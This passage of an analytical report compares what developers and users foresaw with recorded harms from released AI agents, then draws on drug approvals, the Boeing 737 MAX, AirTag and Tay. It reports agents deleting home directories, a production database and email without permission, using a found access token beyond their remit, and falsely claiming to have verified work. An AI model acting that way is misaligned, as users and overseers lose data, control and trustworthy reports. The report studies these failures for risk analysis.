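Counts of agent incidents vary with the definition of an agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Because incident titles often do not mention an agent, it also searched for 98 products by name and for the word "bot". It kept 695 of the 950 candidates it examined. That is more than all the events in Kumar and colleagues' registry, probably because a search that includes bots also finds simpler software.

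*agent-risk* (2026) comes closer to comparing warnings about agents with recorded failures. It used two language models to check 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, along with 30 agent incidents from 2025 and 2026, against a list of 20 characteristics. The aim was to choose features for a risk assessment method, not to find harms the frameworks had missed. Thirty incidents would also be too few to show much about rare harms.

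### The missing study

None of these studies compares predictions for particular consumer agents with what those agents later did. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) does part of what such a comparison requires by matching 1,901 AI incidents with the corporate filings in force on the day each occurred. The filings were written before the incidents, so they are free of hindsight bias, but they cover a company's whole business and don't normally give the probability that a particular product will cause a particular harm.

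The missing study would begin shortly before several named agents went on sale. For each agent, the developer and an independent group would separately list possible harms, including harms to people who do not use the product. They would estimate how often each harm would occur per million tasks, how much damage it would do, and the chance of it occurring at least once within a year. A third party would keep the forecasts sealed so that nobody could revise them after an accident. The developers would record which safeguards they added later.

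After a year, assessors who had not seen the forecasts would decide which harms had occurred. The researchers could then calculate a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A developer who gave a harm a 5 per cent chance would score 0.9025 if it occurred and 0.0025 if it did not. The Brier score doesn't show whether the forecasts were too low or too high, so the researchers would also compare the expected number of harms with the actual number.

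The study would have to be large. In the earlier example of 200 harms, each with a one-in-twenty chance, anywhere from 4 to 16 could easily occur even if the forecasts were accurate and the harms independent. Twenty harms would be good evidence that the developers had been too optimistic, while 13 would not.

The researchers could not rely on news reports for the outcomes. According to Booth, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so nobody could match those harms to a forecast. The researchers would need access to the developers' logs and complaints, and permission from some users to inspect a random sample of completed tasks. In the plumber case, only someone who checked the agent's outgoing messages would find the neighbour's emails among them.

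## Cases of harm from released agents and what had been foreseen

Until somebody runs such a study, the nearest substitute is to look for documents that described individual harms before they happened. A handful of reported cases can show which parts of a harm somebody had expected, though not how often developers are wrong.

All the agents in these cases were already available to users. The 2026 intrusions by laboratories' own agents, such as the one described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), happened during testing and training, so they are not evidence about agents released to consumers.

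### Deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the technology investor Matt Shumer gave the most capable of them, Sol, a cleanup task on his Mac. He was running Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that lets it delegate work to sub-agents. One sub-agent ran a command that would permanently delete his home directory, the folder that holds nearly all of a user's files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the command had deleted most of his files by the time Shumer stopped it.

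*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports two similar complaints. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for and started deleting his home directory. He recovered the files from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost the contents of a live database. He had asked the agent for made-up data for local testing, and it ran the project's tests and then cleared the tables they had used. The project's settings listed the live database as the test database, so a person running the same tests might have wiped it too.

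Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, explained the lost home directories in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Sol sometimes tried to change $HOME, the setting programs use to find the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory instead of the temporary one. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". He said it happened most often when users had given the agent full access to the computer and switched off both the sandbox, which confines the agent to certain folders, and an automatic review of risky actions. The software writer Daniel Vaughan (2026) goes further in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, saying that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or an approval step in place.

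OpenAI had described this kind of harm before the general release of GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports, in the first of its six main points, that the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended. The preview version of the card, published before the release, included the same finding.

The finding came from a simulation in which OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue real coding sessions from the opening parts recorded by its staff, while another model simulated the files and tools. An automated monitor then rated the misbehaviour in each continuation from 0 to 4. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored Sol's actual use inside the company. The card defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, and gives deleting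 data from cloud storage without asking as one example. OpenAI therefore expected the agent to do this sometimes and its users to be surprised.

The card also describes a case much like the later ones. A user at OpenAI had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a shared server). Sol could not find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, particularly during long tasks, and said the absolute rate of such behaviour was low.

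Results were more reassuring on a separate test of accidental data loss, which measured whether a model could finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally well on a score that also required it to complete the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, both in this test and in use. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, partly so that the model could work more independently. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that after the July deletions, Sottiaux promised to update the model's standing instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards to the software around the model.

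Codex users had reported much the same harm months earlier. In February, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive* (2026) reported that a small error in a command had wiped a whole drive. In March, a user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that files had vanished from his desktop and several project folders while Codex had full access. A student in the same thread had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project, but it deleted 700 gigabytes from across the drive. The student suggested that OpenAI add safeguards to deletion commands. By 20 August, after the July cases, OpenAI had made Codex check the target of any deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

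OpenAI recognised that Sol might delete things without permission, judged the rate low, and released it with a warning. Of the four states a harm can be in before release, "accepted" fits this one best. The missing check on deletion targets looks more like a deprioritised fix, since users had asked for something similar in March and OpenAI produced it within six weeks of the July complaints. A series of losses that prompts no change would also fit the normalisation of deviance. But nobody outside the company knows whether the March posts reached the people who could have acted on them, or what else those people were fixing at the time.

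Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, a Romanian report based on one in The Register, says that Lemos had defended the model to colleagues after Shumer's loss and blamed Shumer's broad permissions. Days later he lost his database. He had heard of the harm but thought it unlikely to happen to him, so he under-anticipated it.

Most people who use Codex write software, but OpenAI also offered the model behind it, GPT-5.6, to a wider public. On the day of the general release, it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses the model to gather material from a user's connected apps and files. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the agent was available first in the Mac and Windows apps, to users on every plan. The July reports were about Codex, and ChatGPT Work may well have been safer if it gave the model less access. In OpenAI's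 own tests, its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in simulated browsing and office work.

### PocketOS, a business user

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In late April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its recent backups. Crane writes in his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that a single request to Railway erased them all.

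The agent's request deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. Crane was watching the agent at the time but could do nothing to stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cautionary tales from the British accountancy body. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, so rental firms spent a weekend without recent reservations and customer records. Railway later restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

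Someone had anticipated destructive commands. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that its rules prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool that keeps old versions of files, and Railway's storage is a separate system, so the rule as quoted covered only a similar danger. The agent claimed to have broken every principle it had been given. The Verge advises treating such details with caution, because a chatbot's account of its own reasons may be wrong.

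The deletion also required an access token, a digital key that the agent had found. PocketOS had not realised that this token could delete storage, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. PocketOS therefore under-anticipated the harm because nobody there had imagined it could happen this way. It is harder to tell what Cursor, Anthropic and Railway had foreseen. An instruction not to destroy things shows that its writer had recognised the general danger. The writer may have overestimated the chance that the agent would obey, or may have known the instruction could fail and relied on it anyway.

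In a survey by the research firm Monte Carlo, cited by ICAEW, 64 per cent of business leaders and engineers said their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. If that is typical, many companies that suffer a loss like PocketOS's will have deprioritised or accepted some of the risk, although a company can feel unprepared without expecting a particular accident.

### An agent that lost its instruction

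Summer Yue worked on AI safety at Meta, so she was better placed than most users to expect trouble from an agent. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting and archiving messages without asking and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to switch off her Mac. Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Russian-language report on several such incidents, says the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The archived ones would have remained in the account.

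Yue had sensibly tested the agent on a dummy inbox first, and it behaved properly there. According to ICAEW, she later explained that her real inbox was too large, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so it can lose early instructions during a long task. Her test on a small inbox could not have revealed a fault that appears only in a large one.

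She called it a "rookie mistake". She gave the instruction because she had foreseen that the agent might act without permission, but she had not foreseen that the instruction could disappear, so she under-anticipated the harm. The description by Genasci Smith and colleagues implies that OpenClaw's makers left out guardrails deliberately. If so, they seem most likely to have accepted the risk. However, the description dates from six months after the incident, so it is weak evidence of what they expected in February.

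A safeguard that the agent could not lose would have been more reliable. If the email service had required Yue's approval before every deletion, the length of the conversation would have made no difference. But with thousands of messages to sort, she might have ended up approving deletions in bulk.

### A lost drive and a failed safety test

The victim closest to an ordinary consumer was a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, whom ICAEW identifies only as Tassos M. In December 2025 he was using Antigravity, a Google product that lets people build software by describing what they want. He asked its agent to sort through some files, and it deleted everything on a hard drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the agent so much. In doing so he admitted that he had under-anticipated the harm, but he said this after the loss, so hindsight may have biased his judgment. It is unclear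 what Google expected.

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often uses agents, lost his home directory in August 2026. To keep agents from making a mess, he had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to write a script that would give each one its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains what went wrong. Claude launched a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script. Anthropic's software classed the work as risky and switched it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which tested whether the script would refuse to delete important folders.

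The test correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target and did not delete it. But Opus 4.8 had used the same name for the folder under test and the folder to be removed afterward, so its cleanup deleted 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. Guillemot got most of it back from version records and session logs.

By this time the July deletions had been in the news for weeks. The agent was testing for the same harm it then caused, so people had already imagined the danger. But everyone concerned trusted the precautions too much, so both Guillemot and Anthropic under-anticipated the harm. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, since Fable might have noticed the clash of names. If so, one safety measure made another fail. This is a guess, though, and stronger models have made similar mistakes.

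In September a Claude Code user said he lost 48,218 files when the agent followed shortcuts from a test folder into his real work. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* traces the account to a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, and the AI Incident Database notes that nobody has independently verified the account, so it adds little to the evidence.

### Passwords in shared settings files

Claude Code also appears to have contributed to the exposure of passwords and access keys, a harm that is harder to notice than deletions. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, when users approved a command for reuse, the agent stored it in a settings file, including any password or access key in the command. Some users then published their projects with the settings file included.

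Researchers reportedly found 31,088 distinct secrets in such files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and 5,343 of them, about one in six, still worked. A stranger could use a working key without the person who gave the approval or their employer finding out, and both could be harmed.

Leaked credentials are a familiar danger in software, and many of the IBM developers had worried about leaks from their own agents. A record of approvals is a less obvious source. Few people would knowingly publish a working password, so users probably did not know what the file contained and under-anticipated the harm. Anthropic may have overlooked it or assumed that users would keep their settings private.

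### The cases classified

The table gives the developer's state and the user's state separately. "Unclear" means the evidence does not favour one state over the others.

| Case | Who bore the loss | What someone had foreseen | State for the developer | State for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, December 2025 | The user | Unclear | Unclear | Under-anticipated |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The user | Acting without permission | Possibly accepted | Under-anticipated |
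| PocketOS (business user), April 2026 | PocketOS and the rental firms that rely on it | Destructive commands | Unclear | Under-anticipated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, July 2026 | The users | Deletion without approval | Accepted; the check on targets possibly deprioritised | Under-anticipated by Lemos; unclear for the others |
| Claude's deletion of Guillemot's files, August 2026 | The user | Deletion of the home directory | Under-anticipated | Under-anticipated |
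| Credentials in Claude Code settings, reported November 2026 | Developers and organisations | Leaks in general | Unclear | Probably under-anticipated |

The columns for developers and users differ partly because several users explained in public what they had got wrong, which companies seldom do. The table therefore does not show that users are worse forecasters.

### Which parts of the harm came as a surprise

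A common view of such accidents is that people foresaw the general kind of harm but not its route, frequency or victim. The six cases support the first part fairly well. In four of them, evidence from before the loss shows that someone had the kind of harm in mind: Yue's instruction, the rule that PocketOS's agent quoted, OpenAI's system card and the test that Opus 4.8 ran. Only the system card, in the Codex case, was a developer's published forecast about its own model.

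This result depends on how broadly the harm is described. "The agent may do something the user did not want" covers all six cases but would not have helped anyone prevent them. "The agent will reuse a variable name while cleaning up after a safety test" fits one case exactly, but no forecaster could reasonably have predicted it. A useful standard is whether the description was specific enough to suggest a safeguard. The March warning that Codex was deleting files outside the project folder meets this standard because it suggests checking the target of each deletion. OpenAI's warning that Sol might exceed the user's intent mainly suggests closer supervision, which would not have saved PocketOS's database because it was deleted in nine seconds.

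By that standard, the Codex case counts against the claim about routes. Users had reported in March that Codex deleted the wrong files when it had full access, although the exact mistake with $HOME may have been new. The route was more surprising at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox. In both cases, the person in charge knew that an agent might do damage and relied on a written instruction to prevent it. Guillemot relied on a test. These people misjudged their safeguards, and someone who had listed only the possible harms would have missed that problem.

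These cases don't show that developers underestimated how often the harm would occur. OpenAI said before release that the absolute rate was low. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* later reported that the company knew of only a handful of deletions and called them extremely rare. Both statements could be true, since even a very low rate harms some users across many sessions. OpenAI has published neither the number of sessions nor the rate it expected, so outsiders cannot tell whether its forecast was too optimistic.

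As one would expect, the victim was usually the user who had set the agent to work, as in the deletion cases at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. PocketOS is the clearest exception, since rental firms that had never chosen the agent lost access to their bookings. The AI Incident Database also lists a case in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly exploited a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. That member was in the same position as the neighbour in the plumber case, but lost only a place in a queue. Outsiders are less likely to report such harms, so harms to them may be more common than these examples suggest.

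Other entries in the database concern personal assistants. An assistant called Instinct reportedly sent an email from an investor's account without her approval, and summarised another user's emails after she had disconnected it from her Google account. Meta's Muse agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address and arranged a collection he was not expecting. OpenAI had tested for unapproved emails a year earlier, so the industry knew that danger well. The danger of an assistant keeping a copy of someone's mail after losing access to the account is less obvious, and a team that thought only about what an agent does while connected could have missed it.

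None of the six classified cases involved an attacker, although prompt injection is the danger that developers of browser agents have measured most carefully. Their defences may be working, and victims may not notice a theft, so the cases do not show that developers have worried too much about it. But these cases, like the failures without an attacker in Kumar and colleagues' registry, suggest that ordinary mistakes deserve as much attention as hostile web pages.

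Some of the losses were also less severe than they first seemed. Crane's post had "destroyed" in its title, but PocketOS eventually got its data back. Kudish recovered his files, and Guillemot recovered most of his. But programmers tend to keep backups and version histories, so these recoveries are a poor guide to what would happen to the photographs and letters of someone who keeps neither.

People can also blame agents for faults that lie elsewhere. In December 2025 an agent called Kiro disrupted part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by ICAEW. Amazon replied that an engineer's role had been given the wrong permissions, and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. One could similarly blame Lemos's mislabelled database and PocketOS's overpowered token rather than the agents. But those weaknesses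 may have been harmless for a long time because no person had a reason to look for spare credentials. An agent that searches for ways round every obstacle makes old permission errors much more likely to cause harm, and OpenAI's card had identified that persistence as a cause of misbehaviour.

### Looking for the warning afterwards

Because of hindsight bias, a reader who already knows about a deletion will find the sentence about deletion in a long system card. The GPT-5.6 card illustrated its warning with three incidents. Besides the incident with the virtual machines, Sol had claimed to have verified an equation when it had not, and had copied login credentials to another computer without permission. The July complaints were about deletions. If users had complained about invented results instead, commentators would have cited the paragraph about the equation as the warning.

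In this case the bias probably explains only part of the match. The card lists the tendency to exceed the user's intent among its main points, with a measured comparison to the previous model and advice for users. It plainly treated this tendency as important before anyone lost a home directory.

By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. METR found 18 of the 44 in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from documents that developers had published, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will therefore appear more often in the collection.

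A published warning helps only if people think it applies to them. Yue called her loss a beginner's error, Tassos blamed his own trust, and the student on OpenAI's forum wrote that the deletion was partially their own fault. Reddit users treated the September loss as a failure to follow basic practice. Such explanations are often partly right, since backups and a sandbox would have prevented or limited much of the damage. But the next user can also conclude from them that only careless people lose their files, as Lemos concluded shortly before he lost his database.

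## What earlier technology rollouts show

Accident reports leave out products that turned out as safe as their makers hoped, and consumer agents are too new to have a fuller record. Medicines do have a fuller record, because a regulator approves each new drug on a known date and publishes any warnings it adds later.

### New drugs and the warnings that followed

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. It counted 123 safety events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals from the market on safety grounds. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one event, with the first coming a median of 4.2 years after approval.

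Psychiatric drugs had events at 3.8 times the rate of other drugs, and biologics, which come from living cells or organisms, at 1.9 times. The rate was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit, and 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision. But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so haste alone does not explain the pattern. The FDA may have been quickest to review the drugs with the clearest evidence, and reviewers facing a deadline may have had to leave some doubts unresolved.

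These figures do not show that the FDA was too optimistic. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and it can do so while expecting a third of new drugs to need another warning. Some late discoveries are unavoidable because trials can miss rare side effects. By the 3/n rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect is still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. The count also omits drugs that proved safer than the FDA had feared and useful drugs that it rejected.

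The share of drugs affected depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, of which 36, or 69 per cent, later had a safety action. Most of those actions were ordinary additions to the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Boxed warnings, communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52, or 23 per cent. A large number of warnings may also reflect careful monitoring. MDedge, a medical news service, quotes Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, as saying that the FDA's communications show it follows drugs well after approval.

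### Alarms that proved false

Overreactions are harder to count, because a regulator that restricts something harmless may never find out. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is mostly about warnings that governments ignored, but one chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, covers the opposite mistake. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later research gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the danger did not exist.

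Four cases met this standard. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize to offset a crop disease, which then did much less damage than the year before. In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. The government was also slow to permit irradiated food. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. Hansen and Tickner rejected the rest for other reasons, for example because no regulator had acted.

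The swine flu programme began after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every new flu strain scientists knew of had been followed by a major epidemic. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of danger, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew. Even so, storing the vaccine would have let the government prepare for an epidemic without exposing healthy people to a new risk.

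Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases were accusations, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation, rather than a sample of all the measures that governments had adopted. Some needless rules may never have attracted a complaint. Four out of 88, or 4.5 per cent, is therefore not the share of precautionary measures that turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner's definition also excludes scares that alarmed the public without persuading regulators, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which lowered vaccination rates in Britain.

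In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of the analysis. He argued that it classed some risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. If so, it undercounted false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but still conclude that the fear of overregulation is misplaced. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that critics often call an alarm false before anyone knows whether it is.

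### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Unlike a regulator's totals, the case of the Boeing 737 MAX can show where in an analysis an estimate went wrong, because investigators have read the plane's safety assessment. Two of these airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On each flight, a false reading from a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the sensor still showed the nose too high. On the Indonesian flight, it did so more than 20 times in about six minutes.

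Boeing had considered this hazard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" rating meant that the event was unlikely and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's work. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for the design and for the crew's procedures and training.

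The rating depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow memorised emergency procedures. Guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

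Boeing had also tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. The simulator moved the tail surface as MCAS would have, but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, that false reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots had not reacted in the ways Boeing and the regulator had counted on, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

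The day before the first crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They eventually cut the power to the automatic system and landed safely. Boeing had some reason to assume that pilots could save the aircraft, but it was wrong to count on them doing so. The crew of the Ethiopian flight also appear to have cut the power, but by then the nose was so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that the power later came back on and MCAS activated again.

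Boeing under-anticipated the harm because it had imagined it but rated it too mild. Hindsight bias is less of a problem here than in most accident investigations, because the rating and the assumptions date from before the crashes. It could still affect which assumption investigators chose to criticise, since Boeing had relied on the same ones for other aircraft without a similar disaster. Deception, which a pre-mortem would not have fixed, may also be part of the explanation. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who was charged.

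The FAA's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tail among the design's safety issues. Identifying these issues doesn't require predicting how a frightened person will behave. A company that finds human reactions hard to forecast can often still reduce the harm, for instance by comparing two sensors or limiting how many times a system may act.

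### The AirTag's protection against stalking

Apple released the AirTag, a small tracker for keys and bags, in April 2021. It can also be used to follow a person who does not know it is there. In *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022), Apple says it took this danger seriously in the design and built the first proactive system to warn people about unwanted tracking. The launch features support that claim and also show which victims Apple had protected best.

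| Protection | At launch, April 2021 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert on the victim's phone | iPhones only | Android phones from 2023, and a joint system from Apple and Google in May 2024 |
| Sound from a tracker away from its owner | After three days | After 8 to 24 hours from June 2021; Apple announced a louder tone in February 2022 |
| Help with finding the tracker | The victim could make it play a sound | Apple announced on-screen distance and direction for newer iPhones in February 2022 |
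| Warning to the owner during setup | No message about stalking | Apple announced a message in February 2022 that tracking people without consent is often a crime |

Reports of AirTag stalking followed within months. Gurman's *Apple to increase the privacy of AirTags after stalking reports* (2022) describes the February changes as a response to several of them. According to Gizmodo's *Here's Apple's Latest Plan to Prevent AirTag Stalking*, it quickly became clear that the original safeguards "only did so much", and an earlier update had not ended the problem. Notebookcheck's *Apple's latest "advancements" to the AirTag and FindMy systems* (2022) points out that a victim might get home before an alert appeared, and that the changes did not help people who carried only an Android phone.

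Apple probably under-anticipated how often an alert would come too late, and how easily a victim would miss a quiet chirp from a tracker under a car seat. But it seems to have either accepted or deprioritised the risk to Android users, since it knew that its alerts ran only on its own phones and must have considered people who used Android. In December 2021 it released an Android app that could search for trackers, but the app helped only people who already suspected they were being tracked.

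In its 2022 statement, Apple called misuse rare but gave no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple had expected less stalking than occurred. Apple also described people who received alerts because they had borrowed keys with an AirTag attached. A more sensitive alert system produces more of these false alarms, and people who have had several may ignore a real one. AirTags also had benefits, such as helping a parent recover a child's lost medicine. Apple kept selling them and introduced a new version in January 2026, according to its archive of announcements.

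### What Microsoft missed with Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to praise Hitler and blame Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a Spanish-language teaching case from the University of Texas, says that a "repeat after me" option made this easier. Microsoft deleted the worst messages, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after its release.

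Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay. He said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had critically overlooked the kind of coordinated attack that some users carried out. This account is weaker evidence than Boeing's assessment because Microsoft published it after the event, when it had reason to emphasise how much it had tested, and did not release the test plans.

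Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people in China were using. XiaoIce's record seems to have given the company confidence, but it came from a different public on different platforms, so it was little help in predicting what hostile English-speaking users would try on Twitter. User studies were also unlikely to reveal this, because ordinary volunteers have no reason to spend an evening trying to make a chatbot repeat slogans.

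Microsoft was more careful with Zo, the chatbot that succeeded Tay. Critics complained that Zo ended harmless conversations as soon as someone mentioned religion or politics. Few people reported this as a harm, although it made the product worse for anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects.

### Recurring fears about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few parents today would worry about a child listening to radio plays. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) argues that such fears recur, as they did with novels, radio and smartphones. Politicians respond by asking scientists for answers. Because researchers have no general theory, they start again with each technology, and their results arrive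 too late to guide policy, often after the public has moved on to something newer.

Familiarity seems to calm these fears whether or not they were justified. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. It also mentions Socrates' warning that writing would weaken the memory, and the sixteenth-century scholar Conrad Gessner's complaints that printing was swamping people with information. If familiarity has the same effect with agents, people who have never used one may fear them too much. But experience could also make regular users too relaxed, and an attitude survey cannot show which group judges the risks more accurately.

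*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. It cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared a technology such as the portable camera and later accepted it, and suggests that some current worries about AI may fade in the same way. However, acceptance does not prove the original worry was mistaken. Snapshots helped prompt the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to argue for a legal right to privacy in 1890, and courts and legislatures later created one. People may have grown comfortable with cameras partly because the law had dealt with some of the worst uses.

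The choice of examples also weakens this evidence. Historians of panics write about novels and radio, while cigarettes and asbestos, which also worried people early on, appear in histories of ignored warnings, so neither list can be used to estimate what share of early fears came true. The fears in Orben's examples also concern slow changes in character and well-being, which are very hard to measure. A deleted drive or a missing £400 is much easier to verify, so research on media panics is a better guide to claims that agents will make people lazy or dependent than to claims that they will lose people's files.

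### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Billions of people were due to vote, and AI-made fakes were a large part of its concern. Many commentators expected deepfakes to swing close elections, a prediction specific enough to check. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

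The feared surge of AI misinformation in elections did not follow. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections that *WIRED* had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar material cheaply without AI.

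These counts are good evidence against the prediction of a flood of deepfakes. They are weaker evidence about influence, because one convincing fake just before a close vote could matter more than a thousand that nobody believed. Meta's figure also covers only what its fact-checkers examined, and the company had an interest in a reassuring result. Still, nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election that year, and the burden of proof is on those who predicted it. Later elections may differ because the tools have improved.

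Precautions may have reduced the number of fakes. Meta said its image generator refused about 590,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians in the month before the American election. Many of these were probably jokes, and nobody knows how many would have become serious attempts to deceive. But Grok, a rival AI model with few such limits, could produce pictures of the candidates from August, and there was still no flood of fakes. This suggests that refusals by companies such as Meta were not the main reason a flood didn't happen.

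### The year 2000 problem

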